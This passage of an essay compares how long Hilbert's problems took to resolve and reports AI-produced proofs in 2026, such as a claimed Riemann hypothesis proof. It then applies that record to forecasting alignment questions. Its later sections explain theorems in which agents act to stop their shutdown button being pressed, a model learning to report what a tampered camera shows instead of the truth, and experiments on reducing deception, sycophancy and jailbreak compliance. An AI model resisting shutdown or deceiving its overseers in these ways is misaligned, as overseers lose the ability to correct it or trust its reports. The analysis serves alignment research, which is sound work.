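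This testimony comes from specialists who have reason to think well of their subjects, and nobody can observe how mathematics would have developed without Hilbert's list. Topology, which made van der Waerden's foundation possible, had grown for reasons unrelated to the list. The fourth problem's influence is better documented. It runs from Hilbert to his student Hamel, then to Busemann and to Pogorelov, who said where his idea came from. Yet the fourth problem produced a smaller field than the ninth or the fifteenth.

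It is fair to call the twenty-third problem and half of the fourth failures, because no amount of work could have settled them. That judgment seems too harsh for the ninth and the fifteenth, since mathematicians now have exact theorems that cover most of what Hilbert described. It is nearly accurate for limit cycles, at least for the question Hilbert actually asked.

### Signs of progress without closure

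Someone outside a field can check for progress without waiting for a broad problem to be resolved. Useful signs are definitions that rival groups share, special cases that specialists accept as solved, and exact conjectures that would imply much of the rest of the problem.

| Problem | Shared definitions | Solved cases | Exact conjecture that would imply more | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
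| 4 | Distances with straight shortest paths | All such distances in the plane, if continuous and equal in both directions | None needed for the description | A study of every geometry, which is not feasible |
| 9 | Symmetries of polynomials | All polynomials with commuting symmetries | Langlands's conjectures | Most other polynomials |
| 12 | Abelian fields | The fractions, square roots of negative numbers, and totally real fields by a p-adic formula | Stark's conjectures, for some fields | Most other fields |
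| 15 | Products of geometric conditions | Most of Schubert's numbers | None needed | Agreement on how much Hilbert asked for |
| 16, ovals | Arrangements of a given degree | Degrees below 8 | None accepted | Degree 8 and above |
| 16, limit cycles | H(d) | H(1) | Global Finiteness Conjecture | An accepted bound for any higher degree |

Solved cases are most informative when somebody has listed all the cases in advance, as with the 121 types of loop for degree 2. A reader can then see how much of the work for that degree is done. Without a list, the number of solved cases can grow for decades without showing how much of the problem they cover.

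A conjecture that would imply the remaining cases is weaker evidence that an answer will come early, because it may be harder to prove than the original question was to answer. Langlands's conjectures, for example, cover far more than Hilbert's question about remainders. A case accepted as proved can also turn out not to be, as happened with Dulac's theorem. Before relying on such a case, an outsider can ask whether anyone other than the author has written out the proof in full. Nobody else had done so for Écalle's repair of Dulac's proof more than thirty years after it was published.

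## Larger samples and the changing rate of solution

Hilbert's twelve precise problems have a half-life of 63 years under the strict rule, but with so few problems the true figure could easily be anywhere from 33 to 137 years. Larger samples reduce that uncertainty, but the two estimates discussed here both start from conjectures on Wikipedia, which creates difficulties that a list fixed in 1900 mostly avoids. Both also assume a constant solving rate, which is hard to defend for precise problems after the events of 2026.

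### Two estimates from Wikipedia

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The survival curve behind Bergal's half-life of 117 years falls to zero at 750 years, because mathematicians had solved the conjecture that had been open longest. The group left that point out when it fitted a constant rate, because the method uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm. Bergal warns that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points.

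Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, started from about 160 conjectures on Wikipedia and found reliable dates for 144. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of them, and 84 were still open. A constant solution rate of 0.01 a year described most of the data. At that rate, half of the conjectures would be solved within about 69 years, but a few very long waits would raise the average to 100 years.

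Bergal's summary gives a half-life of "about 100 years", while Hisano and Sornette give a *mean* of 100 years, so the two results differ more than they appear to. As half-lives, the estimates are 117 and 69 years. Chance does not easily explain the gap, since with 60 solutions the 95 per cent interval around 69 years would run only from about 54 to 91. How each group picked its conjectures and fitted its curve probably matters more. The figure from Hilbert's list is close to 69, but its interval also contains 117, so it doesn't rule out either estimate.

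### A growing number of mathematicians

Hisano and Sornette put little trust in their own estimate, because they conclude that there is too little data, and that mathematics has changed too much over the centuries, for a meaningful result.

Their main worry is that the number of conjectures grows over time. In their data it rose by about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they use as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. At that pace, mathematicians posed only 37 conjectures fifty years ago for every 100 they pose this year. Few conjectures are therefore old enough to have waited long for a solution, so long waits are rare among solved conjectures even if mathematicians are slow.

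The size of this effect follows from a short formula. If f(τ) is the true distribution of waits and the number of new conjectures grows at rate a, the waits of solved conjectures follow

e^(−aτ) f(τ)

up to a constant. With a = 0.02 and a true solving rate of 0.01, the two rates add up to 0.03. The average solved conjecture would then have taken 33 years, although the true average wait is 100.

The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for this by keeping open conjectures in the count. It does not correct for the possibility that growth in the number of mathematicians also means each conjecture is solved faster. A problem posed in 1850 had far fewer mathematicians to work on it in its first decades than one posed in 1980, so a single rate for both describes neither period. Hisano and Sornette also tried three kinds of curve in which the chance of a solution changes with a problem's age. These fitted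 about as well as a constant rate, which they kept because it was simplest. The evidence for a constant rate was weak even before AI systems began to prove theorems.

### How fame and solved status distort a list

Hisano and Sornette also found more very old open conjectures on the list than its rate of growth would predict. They infer that Wikipedia is missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to resolve, since people rarely write articles about those.

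Under the constant-rate model, such gaps can greatly change the average wait. If the true average is 100 years, a list that keeps only conjectures that lasted at least 20 years will have an average of 120, and a list that keeps only those solved within a century will have an average of about 42. A list on Wikipedia can contain both distortions, and nobody knows in what proportion.

Problems listed as open can already have been solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a database of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of the database's open entries and reported in January 2026 that it had solved four. For nine others, it found published solutions that had been forgotten. A survival curve based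 on the database's labels would have counted those nine as unsolved.

Wrong labels are less likely on a famous list such as Hilbert's, because more people keep track of it. But fixing a list in advance does not remove the bias from fame. An author who picks problems that several generations have already failed to solve will get a list of problems that take a long time to resolve.

### Scoring a forecast for P versus NP

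In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* a probability of about 50 per cent that somebody would settle the *P versus NP* problem by 2024, a date that has now passed. The problem, which Stephen Cook posed in 1971, asks whether a computer can quickly find a solution to every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid, for example, takes seconds, but finding one can take much longer. As Hisano and Sornette recount, Arbesman and Courtland based their estimate on the waiting times of 18 solved mathematical problems. Hisano and Sornette also included open conjectures and estimated 41 per cent.

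The question was still open at the end of 2024. One common score for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, with 0 for "it did not happen", so lower is better. Arbesman and Courtland get 0.25, and Hisano and Sornette get 0.17. One outcome is too little to judge a method by, but there is a more basic problem with the 41 per cent. Hisano and Sornette say they used the rate of 0.01 and allowed for the growing number of mathematicians. Yet their figure is exactly what the rate alone gives for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024:

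1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) ≈ 0.41

That is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 falls by 2024. By 2012 this one had already survived 41 of those years. With a constant rate, past survival neither helps nor hurts, so only the remaining 12 years count:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) ≈ 0.11

The forecast should then have been about 11 per cent, which would have scored 0.01. If Arbesman and Courtland took their 50 per cent from the distribution of waits measured from 1971, they made the same mistake. Anyone who applies a half-life to an old problem has to count from the day of the forecast.

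Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, still treats P versus NP as unsettled on 29 November 2026. Six days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two formulas for combining the entries of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The only difference is that the permanent has plus signs where the determinant has minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, and Valiant conjectured that no comparably small sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

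Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof requires a number of steps that grows at least like

e^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for a table with n rows and some constant c > 0. Any polynomial nᵏ equals e^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n for every k, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. Computer scientists had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but it does not imply P ≠ NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford, whom RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* cites, thinks that the harder problem will probably need new approaches.

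### Smale's and Clay's lists

Two later lists allow a check that does not depend on Wikipedia. Stephen Smale published 18 problems in 1998, after Vladimir Arnold asked mathematicians for a successor to Hilbert's list, and the Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven prize problems in 2000. Smale and the institute both tried to avoid Hilbert's vagueness. Smale looked for simple statements, preferably precise and ideally with a yes-or-no answer, and the institute had experts write an official description of each problem.

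They did not entirely succeed. Smale's last problem is to find the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human, and would count as a programme under the grading used for Hilbert. The Clay problem on Yang–Mills theories leaves the solver some choice of axioms. The official description of the institute's problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids allows a solver to show that the equations break down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but some readers would rather know whether they can break down without one.

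After comparable periods, mathematicians had solved similar shares of the three lists. By 1926, 26 years after Hilbert's lecture, they had answered two of his twelve precise problems, or 17 per cent. By the summer of 2026 they had answered one of the seven Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture, or 14 per cent. They had fully answered three of Smale's 18 by 2025, or 17 per cent. The later lists share several problems, including the Poincaré conjecture, so they are not independent evidence. Clay also deliberately chose hard problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes as classical questions that had withstood all attempts over many years.

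### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is on all three lists. Alpöge worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. On 20 November he released a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the idea behind the claimed proof to a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which limits how many solutions certain equations can have modulo a prime. His method constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/m solutions. The method uses derivatives to show that the zeros repeat, but whole numbers have nothing that corresponds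 to a derivative. Alpöge, the mathematician in the title, says that he found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude supplied.

The Lean community blog certified the proof a day later. It applied four criteria that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs, had set out the week before:

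1. The formal statement is the right one. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent comparison tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

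The second criterion can be hard to meet. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to comment until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The fourth criterion is there because Lean's own checker had contained a logical bug. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

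The certification covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalized version for the related Dirichlet L-functions. If that claim holds, it would settle the corresponding question for number fields with commuting symmetries, but not for all the fields Hilbert had in mind when he asked for an extension to prime ideals.

No readable account of the proof exists. Reports of a 250,000-page explanation came from a joke that Alpöge had not expected people to believe, as Business Standard explains. He calls the code "full of garbage" and expects much of it to turn out to be unnecessary. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody can claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The Lean community's certification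 came a few hours later, which weakens the doubt about correctness but does not address the other objections.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded its prize, and its rules require at least two years of scrutiny first. In its latest official statement, dated 4 December, the institute says that the principles behind its rules still hold and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects that mathematicians will have to work hard to understand the proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

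### Has the solving rate changed?

One proof cannot show that the solving rate has changed, but others have been announced. In September OpenAI announced solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force, that break down after a finite time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that this result is correct, although most of the written proof is incomprehensible. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed the same result without an outside force. Hindustan Times reported that a numerical certificate their paper depends on was not yet public.

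If the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results are both correct, two of the six remaining Clay problems were resolved within three months. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance that at least two of six problems are resolved in the same calendar year is about 1 in 690, and the chance of at least one such year in 26 is only about 4 per cent. Counting both results lowers the estimated half-life for the Clay list from 110 years, based on one answer in 159 problem-years, to 37 years, based on three. Both estimates are extremely uncertain because they rest on so few answers, and their 95 per cent intervals overlap, so the Clay list alone suggests that the rate has changed but does not prove it.

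The table shows other well-known questions for which an AI system supplied the answer in 2026, or is claimed to have done so.

| Problem | Posed | Answer released | Years | Reported checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often can the same distance occur among n points in the plane? (Erdős's conjectured limit refuted) | 1946 | May | 80 | Nine mathematicians commented in a companion paper |
| Unique Games Conjecture, on how hard it is to find even approximate solutions | 2002 | October | 24 | Lean proof |
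| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits quantum speed-ups on most inputs | 2009 | November | 17 | Accepted by Aaronson, who co-wrote it |
| Is the permanent much harder to calculate than the determinant? | 1979 | November | 47 | Three outside checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean proof |
| How fast can one multiply large tables of numbers? | 1969 | November | 57 | OpenAI's own Lean proof |

The checks on the last two come from Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, which found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that a 2019 attempt at that conjecture turned out to be wrong.

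A table of successes cannot give a rate, because it omits the problems that the systems tried and failed to solve. The release dates also depend on when a company chooses to publish. For instance, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September but appeared on 6 October with hundreds of others.

Erdős's problems are more useful here because Bloom's database lists targets. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open problems on its own, at a few hundred dollars each. That is 2.5 per cent in one campaign, whereas the number of Hilbert's precise problems still open took more than two years on average to fall by the same share. The comparison favours the system, since many of Erdős's problems are minor and had attracted little effort, but the campaign also predates the stronger results of the autumn. Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved and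 652 open problems in the whole database, most of them in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields.

The solving rate for exact questions has very probably risen, but nobody can yet say by how much or for how long. The size of the increase matters a great deal for forecasts. A problem with a solving rate of 1 per cent a year has a 10 per cent chance of being solved within a decade, but at ten times that rate the chance would be 63 per cent and the half-life seven years. Forecasters cannot determine which rate to use from the waiting times between 1900 and 2025.

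AI has also had an uneven effect on the open entries in Hilbert's list. AI systems have produced a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and unconfirmed proofs of the Hilbert–Smith conjecture and of a bound on limit cycles. Each proof concerns an exact statement, and none of the list's open-ended programmes has closed. This is partly because a programme such as "develop the calculus of variations" has no proof to publish, so any help AI systems gave with it would not appear among the solved problems.

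### Why machine checking needs an exact statement

A proof checker compares an argument with a formal statement, which somebody has to write first. Mathematicians had written one for the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude started. They first had to define the zeta function in Lean, and they reported on the project in 2025. In the Mathlib version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns an arbitrary one there. The statement excludes 1 so that this value plays no part in the hypothesis.

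Small slips in a statement can change its meaning. Xena gives an example for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A short Lean version that uses "natural numbers" instead compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An expert will notice that slip at once, but other statements are much harder to check. Specialists consider the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, an exact question, but a draft of its Lean statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups in the classification.

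OpenAI's October release contains a different kind of mismatch. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" could easily conclude that a computer had confirmed the conjecture.

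People also did much of the work that made Erdős's problems suitable for AI. Some of the problems were ambiguous, and Bloom chose the most sensible version of each. DeepMind's team then restricted its May search to problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. Its success rate of 2.5 per cent therefore applies only to problems that people had clarified where necessary and formalised.

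Faster proving shortens only part of the wait for a vague problem. Hilbert's tenth problem took 70 years to settle, and the first 36 passed before mathematicians had a definition of "process". If they had settled it ten times as fast from then on, the total wait would have been about 39 years.

### Whether AI also speeds up definition

This argument assumes that finding definitions and proving theorems are separate activities, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A fast prover can test a proposed definition by checking whether the theorems people expect follow from it, since some of them will fail if the definition is wrong. A prover given the faulty version of Fermat's theorem would quickly return the counterexample with zeros. Buzzard considers Axiom's success in proving the classification of finite simple groups by far the strongest evidence that its definitions are correct. In Hilbert's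 time such a test could take decades, as with the Fuchsian version of the twenty-first problem, where mathematicians noticed only in the 1980s that two readings differed.

AI systems can also write definitions in formal language. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related subjects, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean, which required keeping its interlocking definitions consistent. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Such tools make it easier to turn an informal but well-understood idea into an exact statement, but in both examples human mathematicians had already settled what the terms meant.

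In some more striking cases, an AI system seems to have invented a concept. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she describes OpenAI's proof as built around "a completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information unlike either of the standard ones. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share one mathematical framework, based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions), and suggests this is a sign that AI is creating general tools as well as solving single problems.

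It is not yet known whether the Riemann proof contains new concepts. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many ideas people had already toyed with, while Alpöge's seems to use "completely different ingredients". Keating's colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is new theory and how much recombines known techniques.

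These inventions are evidence against a sharp division between proving and defining, but they all served goals that were already exact. Subhash Khot had stated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and anyone could test a new code by checking whether it led to a proof. Church and Turing had no such test when they defined an algorithm, so other mathematicians had to judge whether the definition captured what people meant by a process. An AI system could quickly produce many candidate definitions and work out which are equivalent. That might well have shortened the 36 years from 1900 to 1936, but the system could not have settled by proof alone which candidate Hilbert's readers ought to accept.

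Avigad and colleagues think the new speed may even make it harder to arrive at better definitions. When people formalize mathematics by hand, they often find that they can adjust a concept to make it simpler or more useful. AI can generate code without this step. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formalization that a group of mathematicians had been working on, of a theorem about sphere packing in eight dimensions. The group tried to clean up the result, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and went back to writing its own version, still with a good deal of help from AI.

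## Applying the record to ill-posed alignment questions

For a question in AI alignment, a forecaster can try to estimate the same two waits, first for an exact version of the question and then for an answer to that version. Few people have tried anything similar. Bergal suggested that solution times in mathematics might help in making a first guess at how long theoretical problems in AI will take, but did not apply them to a particular problem.

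Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied data on mathematical conjectures to forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), though not to alignment. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. To estimate the chance that one year of research would produce it, he drew on four reference classes, including Bergal's set of conjectures, which mathematicians resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Davidson had better data for the conjectures than for the other three classes, but he called them the least informative because he doubted that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI.

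In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed a problem closer to alignment, that of writing down "a concrete description of our values." He listed it with Goldbach's conjecture among problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. He estimated the chance of success from the resources people spend rather than from the time that passes.

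In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, described how a vague question becomes exact. Philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds. Muehlhauser placed the parts of what is now called alignment along the same path but did not estimate how long each step takes.

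*The most important unsolved problems in ethics* takes Hilbert's list as a model for a research agenda in moral philosophy. No published work appears to forecast alignment research from the time Hilbert's problems took to resolve, so the following procedure has no track record.

### The procedure

1. Write the question down as its author posed it, with the date.
2. Grade it with the three questions used for Hilbert's list.
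3. List the exact versions that researchers have proposed or are likely to propose, and note who would accept each one as standing for the original.
4. Estimate the time to definition and the time to answer separately.
5. Adjust both for how much work people and machines are putting in.
6. Widen the range, and allow for the possibility that researchers never agree on an exact version.

The first wait is zero for a question that is already precise. A forecaster dealing with a programme must first choose a part of it to forecast, because specialists may never agree that the whole programme is closed. In 126 years, they have reached that agreement on only one of Hilbert's eleven programmes.

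### Grading four alignment questions

The test is the same as before, but it uses the definitions and experts of 2026. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between research tasks. They call a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, and *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria.

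The three questions leave out how easily people can judge an answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture shows a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically flawed. Kolmogorov's axioms for probability were more like the easy tasks, since specialists came to recognise them as satisfactory without a test. A forecaster should ask whether an answer to an alignment question would be as easy to recognise.

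*Corrigibility* means accepting correction. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces the problem to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. They wanted an agent that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. The question of whether a competent agent can have all four properties is easy to state but ill-posed, because "manipulate" has no agreed definition and experts would not all accept the same solution.

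Two later versions of the problem differ on whether an agent may cause its own shutdown. In 2024 Elliott Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown because he does not assume that an agent should avoid encouraging one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that notices it is about to do enormous harm and asks its operators to switch it off would meet Thorstad's conditions but fail Thornley's, so corrigibility is a partly defined problem.

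Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked in 2021 how people can get a model to report what it knows when they cannot check the report. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief may have tampered with the camera that people watch. If people train the model by rewarding answers that look right, it could learn to describe what the camera shows instead of what has happened to the diamond. The question of whether some training method always prevents this is partly defined too, because researchers have no agreed definition of what it means for a neural network to know something. An answer would be especially hard to recognise, because experts could not tell from the model's answers alone whether it was being truthful or repeating what they already believe.

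The question of how to tell whether a system has the goals its developers intended gets the same grade, because "goal" has no agreed meaning for a neural network. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stated and answered one exact version in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They asked whether any process can decide, for every possible AI model, whether its outputs meet a given standard of alignment.

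No process can judge whether every model is aligned, for much the same reason as in the tenth problem. For any computer program, we can build a model that runs the program and then misbehaves if the program stops. If doing nothing counts as aligned, the model is aligned exactly when the program runs forever. A process that could judge every model could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. If doing nothing counts as misaligned, the same argument works with a model that behaves well after the program stops.

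This probably doesn't settle what developers want to know, because they need to check only one particular system and can choose to build one that is easier to check. Melo and colleagues point out that one can still list provably aligned AI systems.

Reducing a measured failure rate is a precise problem once the model, the tests and the scoring rule are fixed. An example is whether half an hour of training can raise a certain model's score on three tests of deception without lowering its score in mathematics. The tests are only a proxy for the imprecise goal of making the model honest.

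| Question | Yes-or-no form? | Terms defined? | Would experts agree on a solution? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a competent agent accept correction? | Yes | No ("manipulate") | No | Partly defined |
| Can people get a model to report what it knows? | Yes | No ("know") | No | Partly defined |
| Can people tell whether a system has the intended goals? | Yes | No ("goal") | No | Partly defined |
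| Can a fixed amount of training reduce a failure rate on fixed tests? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Precise |

Cotton-Barratt's description of human values would be a programme, because it comes with no test of when the description is complete.

### Exact versions of corrigibility

Researchers have already proposed several exact versions of corrigibility and proved theorems about some of them. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make somebody more or less likely to press it. He makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices, and proves that the agent will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed.

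Suppose, for example, that the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If interfering cuts the probability to 10 per cent, the average rises to 9.4, so the agent interferes.

One of the six assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind interfering in itself. If it counted interference as a loss of 3, interfering would be worth only 6.4 and the agent would leave the button alone. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. The theorem is exact, but people can still dispute whether it describes the agents that anyone will build.

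*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives another negative result, for agents that maximize the total of a single stream of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In some of the environments it considers, the agent can shut itself down, which earns nothing from then on, or permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any it could normally earn. Such an agent has an obvious reason to choose the replacement. The paper proves that no single reward function can satisfy five criteria for corrigibility in every environment of this kind.

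*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a positive result, a way to alter any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The method meets four of five listed conditions, and an extension meets the other, that the agent must make any new agents it creates corrigible too. The paper also criticises Thornley's own proposed solution, in which an agent compares only histories of the same length and so has no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown. According to the paper, such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were certain, so it may still not be corrigible.

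These theorems rest on different assumptions, and specialists have not accepted any version as the question Soares and colleagues asked. The time to definition, counted from 2015, is therefore censored at 11 years. Hilbert's fourth problem is a close parallel, since mathematicians solved several versions without agreeing on one.

### A worked example with two waits

Suppose a question first needs an accepted exact version and then an answer, and that each step has a constant chance of happening per year. If the first wait averages a years and the second b years, the chance of an answer within t years is

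1 − (a e^(−t/a) − b e^(−t/b)) / (a − b)

If the two averages are equal, the formula becomes

1 − (1 + t/a) e^(−t/a)

Here e^(−t/a) is the chance that nobody has found an exact version by year t, and (t/a) e^(−t/a) is the chance that somebody has found one but nobody has answered it.

The tenth problem took 36 years to define and 34 to answer, an average of 35 years per stage, which can serve as an illustration. These figures come from a single problem that mathematicians eventually solved, and they are not estimates for any alignment question.

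| Average time to definition | Average time to answer | Chance of an answer within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 35 years | 3% |
| 35 years | 3.5 years | 17% |
| 3.5 years | 35 years | 17% |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 78% |
| 35 years | None | 25% |
| None, already exact | 3.5 years | 94% |

If answering a question becomes ten times faster but defining it does not, the chance rises from 3 to 17 per cent. Making answering another ten times faster raises it only to 24 per cent, and even instant answers would leave it at 25 per cent, because somebody still has to define the question. If defining and answering both become ten times faster, the chance rises to 78 per cent.

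Splitting the wait into two stages makes early success less likely, even when the average total wait stays the same. A forecaster who used one constant rate with an average wait of 70 years would get 13 per cent instead of 3, because one event is more likely to happen early than two in a row. Davidson found that modelling AGI as a series of goals that researchers have to reach in order also lowered the probability of success in the first decades.

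The formula assumes that work on an answer starts only after researchers accept an exact version of the question, and that a long delay in reaching that version doesn't predict a long delay in answering it. Neither assumption always holds. Kolmogorov defined and solved the problem of axioms for probability in one step, and a question that is hard to state may also be hard to answer.

### Adjusting for effort and uncertainty

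A constant chance per year makes most sense if people do about the same amount of work every year. When Davidson counted researcher-years instead, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 to 8 per cent because he expected the number of researchers to grow.

Cotton-Barratt proposes a simple rule for problems of unknown difficulty, that every doubling of the total work has about the same chance of success. If people have already spent z units of work without success, and the problem could take at most y, then the chance of success by the time the total reaches w is

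ln(w/z) / ln(y/z)

For example, if the problem could take up to 1,000 times the work done so far, doubling that work gives a 10 per cent chance of solving it, and multiplying the work by ten gives a 33 per cent chance.

Cotton-Barratt notes that past failure shows a problem needs more work than it has already received only if people would have recognised a success. This condition matters a great deal for vague questions. With latent knowledge, somebody might already have proposed an adequate method that nobody can recognise as such. He also warns that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty. A series of theorems about corrigible agents could therefore leave the hard part untouched.

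Some of the new effort goes into theory that could make questions more exact. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, aims for impossibility results, early indicators of failure and new algorithms.

Widening the range changes the forecast as well as its margin of error. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that both waits average 10 years, 35 years or 120 years. The chances of an answer within ten years are then 26, 3 and 0.3 per cent. Their average is 10 per cent, three times the figure for 35 years alone, and nearly all of it comes from the 10-year case. If the forecaster also sees a one-in-five chance that researchers never agree on an exact version, as happened with several of Hilbert's programmes, the average drops to 8 per cent.

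### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

Some of the best evidence on the speed of alignment research concerns failures that people could already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The study has two authors at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

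For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so a model that improved from 40 to 70 out of 100 scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

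The scores rose for all ten failures. The leading method for each failure also improved the model's result on another test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same tests. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

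The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. On sycophancy, for instance, the full system closed 29 per cent of the gap in one run and 23 per cent in another.

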